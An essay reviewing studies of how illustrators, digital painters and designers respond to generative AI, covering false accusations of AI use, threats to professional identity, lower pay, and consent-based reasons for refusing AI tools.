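Artists who don't use AI can easily be suspected of using it. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 12,500 participants correctly distinguished AI images from other images only about 62% of the time. If 10 of 100 artists used AI and viewers were right 62% of the time about both groups, they would suspect about six of the ten users and 34 of the other 90. About 85% of their suspicions would then be false. Commissioners presumably check more carefully before they accuse anyone in public, but artists still have good reason to fear a false accusation.

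The need to prove that they didn't use AI also affects how artists develop, because their style now serves as evidence. In the Chinese communities, a sudden change of style can attract suspicion, which gives artists a reason to keep drawing as they always have. One of Taylor and colleagues' interviewees had friends who now tried to draw in a more distinctive style to avoid suspicion.

### When AI supplies the ideas

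Many designers base their professional identity more on solving a client's problem than on making images. Dowsett, Maiden and van Werven (2024) interviewed 56 British designers between November 2023 and March 2024 for *Epistemic Flux*, an early conference paper. The designers worked on graphics, digital products, animation and services, and had an average of 17 years' experience. The lead author, a former creative director, found them through professional contacts, recommendations and portfolio websites.

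These designers took pride in finding the real problem behind a client's brief and thinking of a solution others would have missed. They believed this set them apart from people who could only make things look attractive. A chatbot that produces ideas from a brief competes with that skill, and it also lets clients try coming up with ideas themselves. Designers felt little attachment to ideas that came from AI. One said that the request "went into a box" and something clever came out that the designer could take no credit for.

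The designers were much happier to use AI for production work, such as extending the background of a photograph. They also used it freely for work that other people specialise in. One designer had ChatGPT write copy and wondered why anyone should pay a "low-level copywriter". Similarly, a designer at a furniture retailer might refuse to let AI plan the catalogue but let it write the captions, which used to be the copywriter's job.

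Dowsett and colleagues suggest that people resist AI more the closer it comes to their own expertise. Their interviews fit that idea, but designers may also be worse at spotting weak copy than weak design. That would make them more impressed by ChatGPT than by Midjourney even if neither tool threatened their identity.

Dowsett and colleagues also argue that existing accounts of how people cope with identity threat fit designers badly. In a widely used model by Petriglieri, people either protect a threatened identity, for example by belittling the threat, or change the identity. Several designers did both. One called AI's output "absolute hot garbage" but also expected it to improve until designers were redundant. The researchers conclude that AI changes too quickly for people to settle on one response.

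The interviews do not fully support that conclusion. The designer's two remarks do not conflict, since one is about AI in early 2024 and the other is about the future. All but two people gave only one interview, so the study could not observe anyone adopting one response and later abandoning it.

Other research on designers is more favourable to AI. *Usable but Conventional* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which experienced designers of apps and websites were confident in their originality and empathy, and saw AI mainly as an assistant. They worried more about beginners, who might lose skills or be replaced. That study had only 20 participants, according to *AI Tool Adoption and Loyalty among Product, Industrial, and UX/UI Designers* (2026), which also describes a study of 327 product designers. Whether those designers intended to use AI depended on a combination of factors, such as how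 useful it was, how well it suited the task and whether their organisation supported it. In a third study, 20 expert industrial designers reported pressure to work faster.

In *Generative AI as a Mediator in Creator Collaboration*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) worked with ten visual designers and ten writers from South Korea's games industry. The participants thought that AI could make teamwork more efficient, but that using it could damage their reputation. Younger designers may have different views about which uses of AI are acceptable. *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (2026) found that design students in Milan used AI often, and suggests that they may hand research over to it because they do not see research as part of their creative process. These studies do not establish what share of working designers welcome AI or fear for their jobs.

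### How Chinese painters redrew the line

*Where Does the Human End?* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is based on yearly interviews with Chinese digital painters from 2021 to 2025. The study began with 11 professionals and six hobbyists. Thirteen painters took part every year, and 14 took part in 2025. Because the interviewers spoke to them each year, using the same guide, the study does not depend on people remembering what they used to think. But AI changed over those years. In 2021 the painters had in mind avatar generators and photo filters, not systems that make a picture from a sentence.

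In 2021 one painter described AI as a toy. By 2022 many painters called its pictures soulless or garbage and denied that it created anything. Over the next two years several began to use it for backgrounds, colour schemes and rough sketches to show clients, but made the final choices and corrections themselves. By 2025 the painters' responses to AI had diverged.

One hobbyist now drew every sketch by hand, let AI fill in the base colours, then corrected the mistakes and finished the details, calling this "the only way I feel like the drawing is still mine". In the experiment with people playing journalists, participants likewise felt more ownership when they wrote first and AI polished the text. Another painter used AI for backgrounds but never for a character's face, because that would feel like approving someone else's work. A design student could no longer tell which parts of the work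 to keep from AI. It could handle composition and colour, and the student was no longer sure that character design was beyond it.

The Chinese interviews suggest that some people do redefine the core of their work as AI improves, a question that Butollo and colleagues' single round of interviews left open. Complaints about the quality of AI's pictures faded as the pictures got better, and painters handed more tasks to AI. But worries about copyright and authorship persisted throughout the five years, even among people who used AI more. The hobbyist gave up colouring, which had always been difficult, so convenience as well as principle may have determined which tasks went to AI.

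Illustrators who kept some of their work could still be paid less for each drawing. One used to produce a concept drawing a week and could now produce three or four a day for about the same money. Over a five-day week, that pace would cut the pay per drawing by more than 90%. Five of the 14 painters interviewed in 2025 reported lower salaries, fewer opportunities or unemployment.

Professionals seemed to adopt AI earlier than hobbyists, because colleagues and employers expected them to work fast, but the evidence for this is thin. The study's early adopters include a painter who was a hobbyist in 2021 and turned professional later, and the sample is so small that one case makes a difference.

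### Why some refuse and others adopt

The contrast between artists who refuse AI and designers who adopt it comes partly from who took part in the studies. Jiang and colleagues reached artists through online communities where AI is unpopular, while Dowsett and colleagues relied on a creative director's contacts in the design industry. The studies were also about two years apart. Differences in income, identity, consent and pressure from employers may matter too.

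Lost income is a poor explanation for why artists refuse AI. Of Jiang and colleagues' respondents, 99% disliked AI but only 54% reported a lower income, so at least about 45% disliked it without reporting a loss. They may still have feared one, since illustration has declined on Upwork, though graphic design hardly has. But most of the queer artists did not make a living from their art, and many of them still refused AI. Among the Chinese painters, the need to earn a living pushed people towards AI. Money can encourage or discourage AI use, depending on whether buyers pay for speed or for handwork.

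Identity explains where AI users draw the line better than it explains why others avoid AI entirely. Designers who use AI keep the ideas for themselves, as the painter does with the face. But if illustrators only wanted to protect their drawing, many of them would use AI just for other tasks, such as emails and invoices. Among Jiang and colleagues' respondents, 85% never used generative AI of any kind in their work and 88% never used image generators, so only about 3% used AI but not for images.

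Objections to how companies train AI could explain why some artists refuse to use it even for text, because companies also trained chatbots on people's work without asking. Some of Taylor and colleagues' interviewees gave this reason. In the CREAATIF survey, 56% would protect their online work from AI if they knew how, and only 5% knew that their work had been used to train AI and had agreed to it. But the Chinese painters had the same objection, and many used AI anyway. Consent seems to explain artists' opinions of AI better than whether they use it at work.

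Pressure from employers and clients helps explain why some designers and illustrators use AI, but it does not always succeed. About 34% of Jiang and colleagues' respondents were encouraged to use AI, but only 15% used it at all, so more than half of those encouraged did not use it. People who can choose their clients may find it easier to refuse than employees of a games studio do.

The most plausible explanation is that many illustrators refuse AI because they object to how companies trained it, and because colleagues and clients who share the objection make it easier to refuse. Researchers could test this by offering illustrators and designers at the same companies a tool trained only on work whose makers had agreed to its use. If the illustrators still refused it, lack of consent would not be their main reason.
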